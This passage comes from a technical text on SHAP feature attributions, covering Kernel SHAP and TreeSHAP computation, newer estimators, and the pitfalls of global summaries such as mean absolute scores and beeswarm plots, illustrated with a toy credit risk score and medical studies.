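$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

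Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and all the subsets, the coefficients $\phi_i$ are exactly the Shapley values.

Four features have 16 subsets. Each of the four single features has a weight of 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25, each of the six pairs has 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125, and each of the four triples has 0.25. For the empty set and the full set, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit must match those two payoffs exactly. This makes $\phi_0$ the base value and forces the other coefficients to add up to the output minus the base value. The weights favour the smallest and largest subsets much more strongly when there are many features. With 15 features, a single feature has 1,716 times the weight of a set of seven.

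In the risk score, the two single features have the same weight, so the best fit splits the pair's contribution of 1.5 equally between them, as the Shapley value does.

The regression saves time only when it is fitted to a sample of the subsets. Each sampled subset helps to estimate every feature's value. Lundberg and Lee compared this method, Kernel SHAP, with sampling joining orders on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used 3 out of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times, and Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations for similar accuracy. For a model with $M$ features, the SHAP package by default allows $2M$ + 2,048 evaluations per explanation, enough to cover every subset of up to 11 features. With 79 features, it covers 2,206 of about 6 × 10²³ subsets.

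### TreeSHAP

A decision tree sends an input through a series of splits, such as "has the applicant missed a payment?", to a leaf that holds an output. Random forests and boosted trees combine the outputs of many trees. Because Shapley values are additive, one can compute the values for each tree separately and combine them in the same way. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explainable AI for Trees* that one can compute exact values for a tree without going through every subset.

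The path-dependent mode of the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the training-row counts stored in the tree to handle unknown features. At a split on a known feature, the calculation follows the input's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. The payoff of a subset of known features is the sum of the leaf outputs, each multiplied by the weight that reaches that leaf.

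The risk score fits in a tree that splits on the missed payment ($a$) and then on high debt ($b$). For the applicant with both, the shares and the resulting credits are:

| Leaf output | Neither known | Only $a$ known | Only $b$ known | Both known | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 ($a=1, b=1$) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| 14 ($a=1, b=0$) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | −5.25 |
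| 12 ($a=0, b=1$) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −4.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 ($a=0, b=0$) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Sum | | | | | 4.25 | 3.25 |

Each leaf's contribution to the SHAP values depends only on the features that the tree tests on the way to that leaf. A leaf six splits down involves at most six features, even if the model has hundreds. As TreeSHAP moves down a branch, it keeps one running total for each subset size instead of listing the subsets of those features. Each total records how much weight from subsets of that size has reached that point. TreeSHAP can group subsets by size because the Shapley formula gives all subsets of the same size the same weight.

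For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth at most $D$, the fast algorithm's work grows as $TLD^2$, compared with $TLM2^M$ for going through every subset of the $M$ features. With 1,000 trees of depth 6, 64 leaves each and 79 features, these formulas give about 2 million and 3 × 10³⁰. Lundberg and colleagues checked the fast algorithm against the slow one on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

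### Path-dependent values and background data

The path-dependent mode has a serious weakness when features are correlated. Suppose that half of the applicants have missed a payment, that 80% of these have high debt, and that 80% of the others do not. The same risk score fits in a tree that splits on the missed payment first or in one that splits on high debt first. The two trees return the same score for every applicant, but for the applicant with both features the SHAP values are:

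| Method | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, missed payment split first | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Path-dependent, high debt split first | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Background data, either tree | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The ranking reverses between the first two rows. When the tree splits on the missed payment first, the counts at the debt splits below it reflect how common high debt is among applicants who have missed a payment. So if only the missed payment is known, the calculation uses the correlation. If only high debt is known, it sends half the weight down each branch of the first split, as if debt were unrelated to missed payments. When the tree splits on debt first, the calculation uses the correlation if only high debt is known and ignores it if only the missed payment is known.

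*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives a similar pair of trees, in which the top-ranked feature differs for a non-negligible share of the data. It also shows that path-dependent values need not approach either marginal or conditional SHAP values, even with unlimited data. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), a feature's value is positive in one tree and negative in another with the same leaves. These differences come from inside the model, but they don't show how it computes its output, because a reader can't work out the order of the splits from the values.

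TreeSHAP's other mode uses background data to compute marginal SHAP values. It sends the input and one background row down the tree together. When the two rows take different branches, it follows both and records which row supplied the feature's value. At each leaf it needs only two counts: the number of features on which the rows split, and how many of those took their value from the input. It then averages the results over all the background rows. Like all marginal SHAP values, these don't depend on how the trees are structured.

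However, computing time grows with the number of background rows. Lundberg and colleagues used 200, and the SHAP documentation suggests 100 to 1,000. Preprocessing can reduce the time needed to explain a whole dataset. According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), the PLTreeSHAP algorithm takes time that grows with the number of explained rows plus the number of background rows, rather than with their product as in the original method.

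The SHAP package uses the background-data mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) calls the path-dependent mode the most widely used. Anyone who wants to know which inputs a tree model relies on should therefore supply background data. The package also has an "approximate" option, which considers only one joining order, the order in which the tree splits on the features. For the risk score with independent features, if the tree splits on the missed payment first, this option gives 3.5 and 4, the values for that order.

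### What sampling would have cost

Lundberg and colleagues compared TreeSHAP with sampling on data from 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease, covering 10,745 visits and 333 features. They counted an estimate as precise enough when its standard deviation across repeated runs was below 1% of the tenth-largest feature's effect. Sampling would have taken almost 2 CPU days to reach that precision for ordinary SHAP values. It would have taken over 3 CPU years for interaction values, which divide each output among the 55,278 pairs of features as well as the single features.

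If anything, the comparison favoured sampling, because it used a single background row, the average of the data. TreeSHAP made it practical to explain every row of a medical dataset, which the global charts required. But the result is weak evidence about neural networks or other models without tree structure, for which sampling is still the usual choice.

### Recent estimators

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are more accurate with the same number of evaluations. Much of the gain comes from pairing each sampled subset of features with the subset it leaves out. *Shapley Values* (2025) found that paired Kernel SHAP was already very accurate in its example with a sample of 256.

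Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explained why pairing works. Shapley values depend only on the differences $v(S) - v(S^c)$, where $S^c$ is the complement of $S$. To see this, take a joining order in which feature $i$ joins the group $S$. In the reverse order, $i$ joins everyone who came after it the first time. Its two credits add up to

$$\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v((S \cup \{i\})^c)\bigr] - \bigl[v(S) - v(S^c)\bigr],$$

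which contains nothing but such differences. Any part of the payoff that is the same for a subset and its complement cancels, and without pairing that part only adds noise.

OddSHAP fits only the part that affects the SHAP values and includes interactions among features. On a health-survey task with 79 features and 5,864 evaluations, its mean squared error was 0.000058. Sampling the orders in which features join had an error of 0.0035, about 60 times as large. OddSHAP had the lowest error on all four tasks with 60 or more features, but at least one other method had a lower error on each of the four smaller tasks. *PolySHAP* (2026) also adds interaction terms to Kernel SHAP's regression, which improves its accuracy, but the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable as features are added.

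In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit a simpler model, such as a set of trees, to the sampled payoffs. They calculate that model's Shapley values exactly, then use sampling only to correct for its errors. The method's error was up to 11 times lower than with sampling joining orders and 6.5 times lower than with Kernel SHAP. With few samples, the tree version did worse than Kernel SHAP because the trees had too little data to learn from.

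Another approach is adaptive and uses the payoffs already computed to choose each new subset. An earlier version could take hours or days to choose the subsets. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cut this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. In the same total time, the method now beats non-adaptive ones if each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. It therefore suits large neural networks better than small, fast models.

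For trees, the recent gains are in speed. Quadrature-TreeSHAP uses the fact that a feature's Shapley value is its expected contribution when every other feature is included with probability $p$, averaged over all $p$ from 0 to 1. In a tree this contribution is a polynomial in $p$, and Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight well-chosen values of $p$ give the average to the limit of machine precision. On 12 benchmarks, their method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors, and 3.80 to 58.11 times as fast for pairwise interactions. XGBoost (2026), a widely used library for boosted trees, adopted it in version 3.3.0. The method computes path-dependent values, which still depend on the tree's layout.

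### Why noise inflates global scores

Sampling error distorts a global score more than it distorts a single explanation. For one input, an estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low. Averaging signed values over many inputs would largely cancel these errors, but the usual global score averages absolute values, which turns negative errors into positive ones.

Consider a feature whose true SHAP value is 0 for every input, and suppose that its estimates have normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its expected global score is

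$$\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma.$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the feature scores about 0.40. Explaining a million inputs instead of a thousand does not lower this score, because the average converges to about 0.40. Taking four times as many samples per input halves $\sigma$ and lowers the score to about 0.20. A better estimator also lowers the score. If mean squared error fell by a factor of 60, as in the comparison of OddSHAP with sampling joining orders, the score would drop to about 0.05.

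The bias is largest for unimportant features. With the same errors, a feature scores about 0.58 if its true values are all 0.5 in size, 1.01 if they are all 1, and 2.00 if they are all 2. Noise therefore rarely changes the top of a ranking with clear leaders, but it can change the order at the bottom. For example, a feature with no effect but noisy estimates would score 0.40 and rank above a feature with a real effect of 0.3 and precise estimates.

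If the model never uses a feature, sampling the orders in which features join gives that feature a value of exactly zero, because changing it never changes the output. Kernel SHAP can give it a nonzero value if its presence in the sampled subsets happens to correlate with interactions among other features. TreeSHAP has no sampling error of this kind.

Even exact SHAP values can overstate how well a feature predicts the outcome. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that global SHAP scores can be inflated for uninformative features that take many different values. Such features give a tree many places to split, so it can use them to fit noise in its training data. One correction shrinks each feature's SHAP values according to how well they agree with SHAP values from data the model was not trained on. This correction is useful for judging what predicts the outcome, but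 the uncorrected score better describes the model, because a tree that has learned noise from a feature does rely on that feature.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) also studies how important features are in the world, and treats the model as an estimate of the true relationship between features and outcome. It shows that errors in the model bias the global score, and gives the first confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP values in this setting. The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, which makes the standard theory hard to apply, so the paper replaces it with a smooth curve that approaches the absolute value as the amount of data grows.

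### Checking the error

The quickest check is to add up the SHAP values and the base value and compare the total with the model's output. The SHAP package does this by default for tree models. A mismatch can come from a programming error, from comparing log-odds with probabilities, or from rounding error in a supposedly exact algorithm. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses the largest mismatch to test tree algorithms and counts anything above 0.0001 as broken. Linear TreeSHAP ran 4 to 20 times as fast as TreeSHAP on its five text datasets, but Wettenstein and colleagues warn that it is numerically unstable.

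Checking that the values add up to the correct total does not measure sampling error, because Kernel SHAP enforces that total and the credits from any single joining order also add up to it.

To measure sampling error, one has to repeat the calculation with different random subsets. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the usual 95% confidence interval for the average of $T$ independent estimates,

$$\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{T}},$$

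where $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, estimates the variance from the sampled subsets themselves and never draws the same subset twice, so the error falls to zero once the sample includes them all.

A global score can be too high even if repeated runs agree, because the upward bias is the same every time. Recomputing the score with four times as many samples per input is a better check. If a feature's score falls by nearly half, most of the original score was noise. If it barely changes, sampling error is probably not the reason for the feature's rank.

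Repeated runs also don't reveal error from the background data if they all use the same rows. For the applicant with a missed payment and high debt, the value of the missed payment is 7, 10, 0 or 0, depending on which of the four kinds of applicant makes up the background. The average is 4.25, but the standard deviation is 4.4, so the value from a random background of 100 rows is typically off by about 0.44, and from 1,000 rows by about 0.14. Exact algorithms have this error too, and explaining more inputs with the same background doesn't remove it. The remedy is to draw a second, larger background sample and see whether the values or the ranking change.

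Global scores also vary with the choice of inputs to explain. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) treats each score as an average over a sample of inputs, with its own uncertainty. Two features whose scores differ by less than that uncertainty may swap ranks in a different sample from the same population, even if every individual SHAP value is exact.

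## Combining per-input values into a global account

A health survey of 14,407 people with 79 features each yields more than a million SHAP values. Nobody can read that many, so analysts condense them into a score or a chart, and every way of doing this loses something. The risk score shows exactly what is lost, because it has only four possible inputs:

| Applicant | Score | SHAP value of missed payment | SHAP value of high debt |
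|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | −2.75 | −1.75 |
| Missed payment only | 14 | 2.75 | −3.25 |
| High debt only | 12 | −4.25 | 1.75 |
| Both | 22 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

In each row, the two SHAP values add up to the score minus the base value of 14.5.

### The mean absolute SHAP value

The simplest summary would be the average of each column, but both columns average 0. If the features are independent and the explained rows are also the background data, each feature's positive and negative values cancel. The usual global score therefore ignores the signs. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ on input $i$, the score over $m$ inputs is

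$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\phi_{ij}|.$$

A missed payment scores (2.75 + 2.75 + 4.25 + 4.25)/4 = 3.5, and high debt scores 2.5. Most global SHAP explanations are bar charts of these scores with the longest bar at the top.

Signed averages are still useful for part of a dataset. Among applicants with high debt, the SHAP values average 0 for a missed payment and 2.5 for high debt. Their sum is the difference between this group's average score, 17, and the base value, 14.5.

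The global scores of 3.5 and 2.5 are half the average effects of 7 and 5, because half of the applicants have each feature. In general, if a yes/no feature is independent of the others, always moves the output in the same direction, and has an average effect of size $c$, its score is $2p(1-p)c$, where $p$ is the share of inputs that have it. The score therefore depends on how common the feature is as well as on how the model uses it. If only a tenth of applicants had missed a payment, missed payments would score 1.26 and high debt 1.30 under the same model, reversing their ranking.

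Lundberg and colleagues hold that averaging SHAP values over a dataset gives a global measure that keeps their theoretical guarantees. This is true of signed averages, which still add up to the average output minus the base value, but not of absolute averages. The absolute averages of 3.5 and 2.5 add up to 6, but applicants' scores differ from the base value by only 3.75 on average, because one feature often raises the score while the other lowers it.

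The bars also don't show direction or interactions. The model $8.5 + 7a + 5b$ has no interaction but gets the same two scores. *Integrating 72-h BUN/Cr trajectories with interpretable machine learning for 28-day mortality* reports these bars for a model that predicts death after acute stroke. Over 841 test patients, age scored 0.487 in log-odds, glucose 0.296 and delirium 0.207. An age contribution of 0.487 multiplies or divides a patient's predicted odds of death by about 1.6, but the bar doesn't show which. The study added other charts for this reason, and they showed that glucose did not have a straight-line relationship with predicted risk.

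### Beeswarm plots and rare effects

A beeswarm plot, also called a summary plot, replaces each bar with a row of dots, one for each input. A dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value for that input, and its colour shows whether the feature's own value is high or low. The plot stacks dots that would overlap, so the row is thicker where a SHAP value is more common. For the risk score, the missed-payment row has dots at −4.25 and −2.75 in the colour for "paid on time", and at 2.75 and 4.25 in the colour for "missed". Unlike the bar, the row shows the direction of the feature's effect. It also shows the spread within each colour, which is a sign of an interaction.

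The plot doesn't show which dots belong to the same applicant. A reader who sees a missed-payment dot at 4.25 can't tell which high-debt dot goes with it, and so can't reconstruct any applicant's score.

Beeswarm plots are most useful for effects that are large but rare. Suppose the bank adds 50 points for a past bankruptcy, which 1% of applicants have, regardless of their payments and debt. The SHAP value of this feature is 49.5 for those applicants and −0.5 for everybody else. Three ways of scoring the features give:

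| Feature | Mean absolute | Mean squared | Largest absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3.5 | 12.8 | 4.25 |
| High debt | 2.5 | 6.8 | 3.25 |
| Bankruptcy | 0.99 | 24.75 | 49.5 |

Bankruptcy ranks last by the usual score and first by the other two. Whitehouse and colleagues name the mean absolute and mean squared values as the two most common global scores, so analysts following ordinary practice could disagree about which feature matters most. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* documentation, the software orders features by mean absolute value and shows only ten by default, so in a model with many features, one with large SHAP values for only a few inputs may not appear. SHAP's *heatmap plot* documentation shows how to sort by the largest absolute value instead, though that ranking can depend on a single unusual input.

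Lundberg and colleagues used a beeswarm plot to find rare risks in a model of mortality. Their data came from a US survey that examined people between 1971 and 1974 and followed them until 1992. Of the 14,407 people in the dataset, 4,785 had a recorded death. The model used boosted trees to predict the logarithm of the hazard, a person's relative rate of dying. Age mattered most, followed by sex. Being a man added about 0.6 to the predicted log hazard, as much as about seven extra years of age.

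Blood protein had a short bar, but high levels greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. Many other medical measurements also had long tails, always towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that there are many ways to die abnormally early and few ways to live abnormally long. The plot supports this as a description of the model, since a rare trait that greatly lowered predicted risk would have produced a tail in the other direction. It is weaker evidence about people, because the tails come from unusual measurements, and the model had the fewest examples of these to learn from.

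### Dependence plots

A SHAP dependence plot shows one feature in more detail. Each dot is again one input, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. The pattern of dots shows whether the feature's contribution rises steadily, levels off or changes direction.

In the mortality model, the contribution of systolic blood pressure turned upwards between 120 and 140 mmHg, where doctors already knew that risk begins to rise. The dots also spread vertically. Among people with a reading of 180, the contribution to the log hazard ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. Lundberg and colleagues coloured the dots by age and found that most of the spread followed age, with high blood pressure adding more to the predicted risk of younger people. An older kind of chart, the partial dependence plot, averages the model's output over everyone at each value of a feature, so it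 would have shown a single curve without this variation.

Dependence plots come closer than bar charts to showing the input–output rule, but their vertical distances are easy to misread. For the risk score, the dots for low-debt applicants are at −2.75 without a missed payment and 2.75 with one, a difference of 5.5. For high-debt applicants, the difference is 8.5. A missed payment actually raises the score by 4 for low-debt applicants and by 10 for high-debt applicants.

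The chart is misleading because SHAP divides an interaction equally between the two features. Missing a payment also changes the SHAP value of high debt, which has its own chart. For a low-debt applicant, that value falls from −1.75 to −3.25, so the total effect of missing a payment is 5.5 − 1.5 = 4. For a high-debt applicant, it rises from 1.75 to 3.25, so the total effect is 8.5 + 1.5 = 10. The chart correctly shows that the effect varies with debt, but it shows only half of the variation (3 instead of 6).

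### SHAP interaction values

SHAP interaction values report the shared part separately, as credit to pairs of features. For two features $i$ and $j$ out of $M$, Lundberg and colleagues define

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{2\,(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket measures how much more feature $i$ adds when $j$ is already known than when it isn't. The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction into equal halves, $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its interactions.

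For the applicant with both a missed payment and high debt, the bracket is 22 − 18 − 17 + 14.5 = 1.5, and half of that is 0.75. The values form a matrix:

| | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| High debt | 0.75 | 2.5 |

Each row adds up to the feature's SHAP value, and the whole matrix adds up to 7.5. The main effects change only in sign across the four applicants. The interaction entries are 0.75 when the applicant has both features or neither, and −0.75 otherwise. Someone with the four matrices could work out that a missed payment adds 4 when debt is low and 10 when it is high. They would know the whole input–output rule, but not whether the program multiplies or looks the scores up in a table.

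In the mortality model, men always had a higher predicted risk than women of the same age, so the ordinary charts showed little about how that gap changed with age. The interaction values for age and sex showed that the gap was widest at about 60. Lundberg and colleagues suggest cardiovascular disease as a plausible reason.

They applied the same tools to the kidney data described earlier, with a model that predicted whether a patient would reach end-stage disease within four years. Predicted risk began to rise at a systolic blood pressure of about 125. A high level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product the kidneys normally remove, raised the predicted risk more when the patient also had a high white blood cell count. A high count is a common marker of inflammation, so the researchers took this as support for the idea that inflammation speeds the loss of kidney function. The chart is not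 enough to show that, because the model learned from records of patients in ordinary care, and the same pattern could arise if a third condition raised both measurements in patients who were already declining. The finding is better supported as a description of how the model uses the two measurements.

Interaction values for pairs become confusing when three features interact. In the earlier example of $f = x_1x_2x_3$, each feature has a SHAP value of 1/3. The formula gives 1/4 to each of the six entries for pairs, two of which are in each feature's row. Each row must add up to the feature's SHAP value, so the feature's main effect is set to 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. A reader would conclude that each feature lowers the output by itself, when it has no effect by itself.

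*Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) introduces TreeSHAP-IQ, a method that calculates interactions of any size for tree models and so can report three-way effects separately. This can mean reporting far more values, since the kidney data has 55,278 pairs of features but about 6.1 million triples. The paper offers charts to make the values easier to read, but leaves it to future user studies to test whether seeing higher-order interactions helps people understand a model better.

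### Grouping inputs by their explanations

One can also cluster inputs by their SHAP values, which has two advantages over clustering the raw data. SHAP values are all in units of the model's output, whereas raw features such as age in years and income in dollars have no common unit. Features that the model barely uses also hardly affect the clusters, because their SHAP values are near zero, at least with marginal SHAP.

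In the risk score example, the applicant with high debt scores 12 and the one with a missed payment scores 14, but their SHAP values are far apart, at (−4.25, 1.75) and (2.75, −3.25). Grouping applicants by their SHAP values separates people who get similar predictions for different reasons.

Lundberg and colleagues found such groups among the people in the mortality data. For the kidney patients, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They found two main kinds of risk factor, one associated with blood creatinine and the other with urine protein. Doctors already measure both, because each can reveal disease that the other misses. The same analysis of the raw data did not show this pattern.

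Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, tested the approach on simulated data whose structure they knew, with 1,500 points, ten features and three classes. Points usually landed in the third class if the first two features had opposite signs, which could happen with the first positive and the second negative, or the reverse. The raw data showed no groups, but the SHAP values from a single decision tree, a set of boosted trees and a neural network all separated these two cases.

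The method worked less well on images of handwritten digits. A convolutional network, which detects strokes wherever they appear in a picture, recognised 98% of the test digits, compared with 96% for boosted trees and 80% for a decision tree. Yet the network's SHAP values formed clear groups only for 5, 7, 8 and 9, while the boosted trees' values separated the digits better. Lin and Fukuyama explain that the same stroke falls on different pixels in different pictures, so two images of a 3 can have quite different SHAP values even if the network recognises them in the same way. Single pixels were too small as features to describe what the network detects, so the lack of clear groups is little indication of how well it distinguishes the digits.

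The decision trees' SHAP values broke into many small clusters, one for each leaf. Any other program with the same outputs would have the same marginal SHAP values and therefore the same clusters, so the clusters don't show the tree's internal structure. Some clusters could also come from UMAP, the technique Lin and Fukuyama used to flatten the SHAP values into two dimensions. They warn that it can invent groups and misplace them relative to one another.

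Lin and Fukuyama also suggest using the groups to choose treatments. In data on Alzheimer's disease, boosted trees relied mostly on an interview-based dementia rating to identify one group of patients, and more on a short test of memory and language to identify another. They propose that treatments aimed at the abilities each test measures might suit the two groups differently, but the data include no test of this. The groups differ in which measurements led the model to its diagnosis, and slightly different test scores could put two patients with the same disease in different groups.

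### Dividing accuracy instead of output

All these summaries describe what moves the model's output, whether or not the output is right. Shapley additive global importance, or SAGE, divides the model's accuracy among the features instead. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define its payoff as the reduction in average loss when the model learns the features in $S$:

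$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr].$$

Here $Y$ is the true answer, $\ell$ is the loss, $f_S$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$, and $f_\varnothing$ is the base value.

Suppose the risk score is always exactly right, and the loss is the squared error. A forecaster who knows nothing about an applicant predicts 14.5 and has an average squared error of 20.75. Knowing only the missed payments reduces the error to 8.5, knowing only the debt reduces it to 14.5, and knowing both reduces it to zero.

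| Joining order | Average squared error | Credit to missed payment | Credit to high debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, then high debt | 20.75 → 8.5 → 0 | 12.25 | 8.5 |
| High debt, then missed payment | 20.75 → 14.5 → 0 | 14.5 | 6.25 |
| Average (SAGE value) | | 13.375 | 7.375 |

Unlike mean absolute SHAP values, these have a meaningful total, the 20.75 by which the model reduces the error. When the model is exactly right, 20.75 is also the variance of its output. Statisticians divided variance this way long before SHAP. According to *Shapley Explanations*, a method from 1980 took each feature's contribution to the variance explained by a linear model and averaged it over all orders of the features.

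Now suppose the true figures are random numbers that average 14.5 and are unrelated to the applicants. Giving the model each feature makes its predictions worse, and the SAGE values become −13.375 and −7.375. The mean absolute SHAP values are still 3.5 and 2.5, because the model hasn't changed.

A model can use a feature whose SAGE value is zero. If the true figures are always half as far from 14.5 as the model's scores are, both SAGE values are exactly 0. The scores are then on the correct side of 14.5 but too far from it, and the benefit and harm cancel. SAGE is therefore what a developer needs to find which features improve the model's predictions, but an auditor who wants to know which features affect applicants' scores needs SHAP values of the output.

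SAGE values equal the average, over all inputs, of the SHAP values of the loss, but a sampling algorithm can calculate them faster than explaining every input separately. It repeatedly draws a random input and a random joining order, adds the features one at a time and records the change in loss. The averages become precise even though no single input gets a precise explanation. In experiments by Covert and colleagues, explaining every input separately took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations. Their software reports a confidence interval for each feature.

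One test of whether SAGE finds predictive features involved training new models on thousands of random subsets of the features and comparing each model's performance with the total importance of its features. SAGE had the highest correlation on three of five datasets. Its lead was tiny, for example 0.994 against 0.992 for permutation tests, which shuffle one feature at a time and measure the loss of accuracy. The test did not include mean absolute SHAP values, so it doesn't show how much worse the usual bar chart would have done.

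### Monitoring a model in use

Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP values of the loss to monitor a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. The data covered 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year of data and ran it on the next three years as if it were in use.

Two-thirds of the way through the data, the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 were deliberately swapped. The model's overall error showed no sign of the swap, because few procedures took place in those rooms. But the loss values for the "room 6" feature jumped from negative (reducing the error) to positive (increasing it).

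The charts also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. The general-anaesthesia feature suddenly began to increase the model's error, and the researchers traced this to a broken link in one hospital's record system that had left the field blank. A feature for atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure, reduced the error at first but gradually came to increase it. New catheters and staffing changes had made the procedure faster, but the model still predicted the old durations.

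These two discoveries are better evidence than the planted swap, because the researchers already knew which chart to check for the swap. A hospital with 2,185 features would have to watch 2,185 charts, and some would show jumps by chance. The trend for the heart procedure still stood out, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The method also needs the true outcomes. A hospital learns how long a procedure took on the same day, but a model that predicts twenty-year mortality could be wrong for years before the error appeared in the loss.

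### How certain a global ranking is

A bar chart ranks every feature, even when the scores are too close to justify the order. *Confident Feature Ranking* illustrates this with a model of bicycle rentals. Across 1,000 samples of 50 rows each, one ranking appeared 69.4% of the time. Another, in which the month and whether it was a working day held different positions, appeared 29.1% of the time.

To address this, the paper gives each feature a range of ranks. It compares every pair of features using a paired t-test on the differences between their absolute SHAP values for each input, and corrects for the number of tests. A feature's best possible rank depends on how many features are significantly above it, and its worst on how many are significantly below. In the risk score, the difference between the absolute values for missed payments and high debt averages 1, with a standard deviation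 of about 1.06. With 50 applicants, the standard error of that average is 0.15, which is small enough to rank the two features reliably.

This procedure treats the model as fixed, but a tree's outputs would also change if it had been trained on somewhat different data. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* examines how far the values in the leaves could move before two features changed places in the ranking. Comparing each feature's range of possible scores can mislead, because the lowest score for one feature and the highest for another may require different leaf values. The paper instead considers the difference between the two features' scores for each possible set of leaf values. Sometimes this method can't determine which of the top two features ranks higher but can still certify that both rank above the third.

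Neither method shows the direction of a feature's effect, which the bars also leave out. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) propose a table that reports both importance and direction. They fit a linear regression to the model's output using the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, with all variables on a common scale. The table lists each feature's SHAP score next to its regression coefficient and a confidence interval. It also reports fidelity, the share of the variation in the model's output that the regression reproduces, and how much the coefficients change across resamples of the data.

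For the risk score, the coefficients are 0.77 for a missed payment and 0.55 for high debt. The fidelity is 0.89, with the remaining 11% due to the interaction. A feature can also have a high SHAP score and a coefficient of zero. This happens, for example, when the output depends on $x^2$ and $x$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. High and low values of $x$ then both raise the output, which a straight line can't capture.

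Kim and colleagues found large differences among random forests trained on seven real datasets. For power plant output, every selected feature had a clear direction, and fidelity was 0.98. For bicycle rentals, 36% of the selected features had no clear direction, and fidelity was 0.40. For California house prices, fidelity was about 0.78, but the coefficients were the least stable, so a regression can fit well overall even when its coefficients change from sample to sample.

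The confidence intervals don't account for the features having been selected using the same data. They also describe the best straight-line fit to the model, however poor that fit is, so with enough rows a coefficient can have a very narrow interval and still describe the model badly. Fidelity is therefore the first number to check.

A ranking can be certain for one model but not hold for another trained on the same task. In Lin and Fukuyama's simulated data, all three types of model ranked the two features that determined the classes at the top. With the handwritten digits, they disagreed about the most useful pixels. With the Alzheimer's data, all three ranked the dementia rating first but disagreed about what came next. Their accuracies were close, at 92% for the decision tree, 93% for the boosted trees and 91% for the neural network. The network was tested on fewer patients because it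 could use only complete records, so some of the disagreement may come from the data. A researcher studying which measurements matter in Alzheimer's disease has reason to be wary of any single model's ranking below first place. The disagreement matters less to a hospital checking the model it uses, because only that model's ranking describes the predictions the hospital gets.

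## Deciding whether a low-scoring feature can be ignored

People most often use a global SHAP ranking to decide which features deserve attention. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists examples from scientific papers. A paper on wastewater treatment picked 4 of 32 features for closer study, and one on ageing picked 20 of 48 medical measurements. Another, on brain scans and alcohol misuse, counted a feature as significant if its score was at least twice the average. Scientists are usually careful about deleting features, but they tend not to discuss the ones that score below the cutoff. It therefore matters whether a low score means that the model can do without the feature.

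### What it means to discard a feature

Bhattacharjee and colleagues define this for a function $f$ and a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$. Feature $i$ can be discarded over $\mathcal{X}$ if, for all inputs $a$ and $b$ in $\mathcal{X}$,

$$a_j = b_j \ \text{for every } j \neq i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(a) = f(b).$$

A feature can be discarded only if the other features are enough to determine the output. Neither feature of the risk score can be discarded, because two applicants with the same debt get different scores if only one of them has missed a payment.

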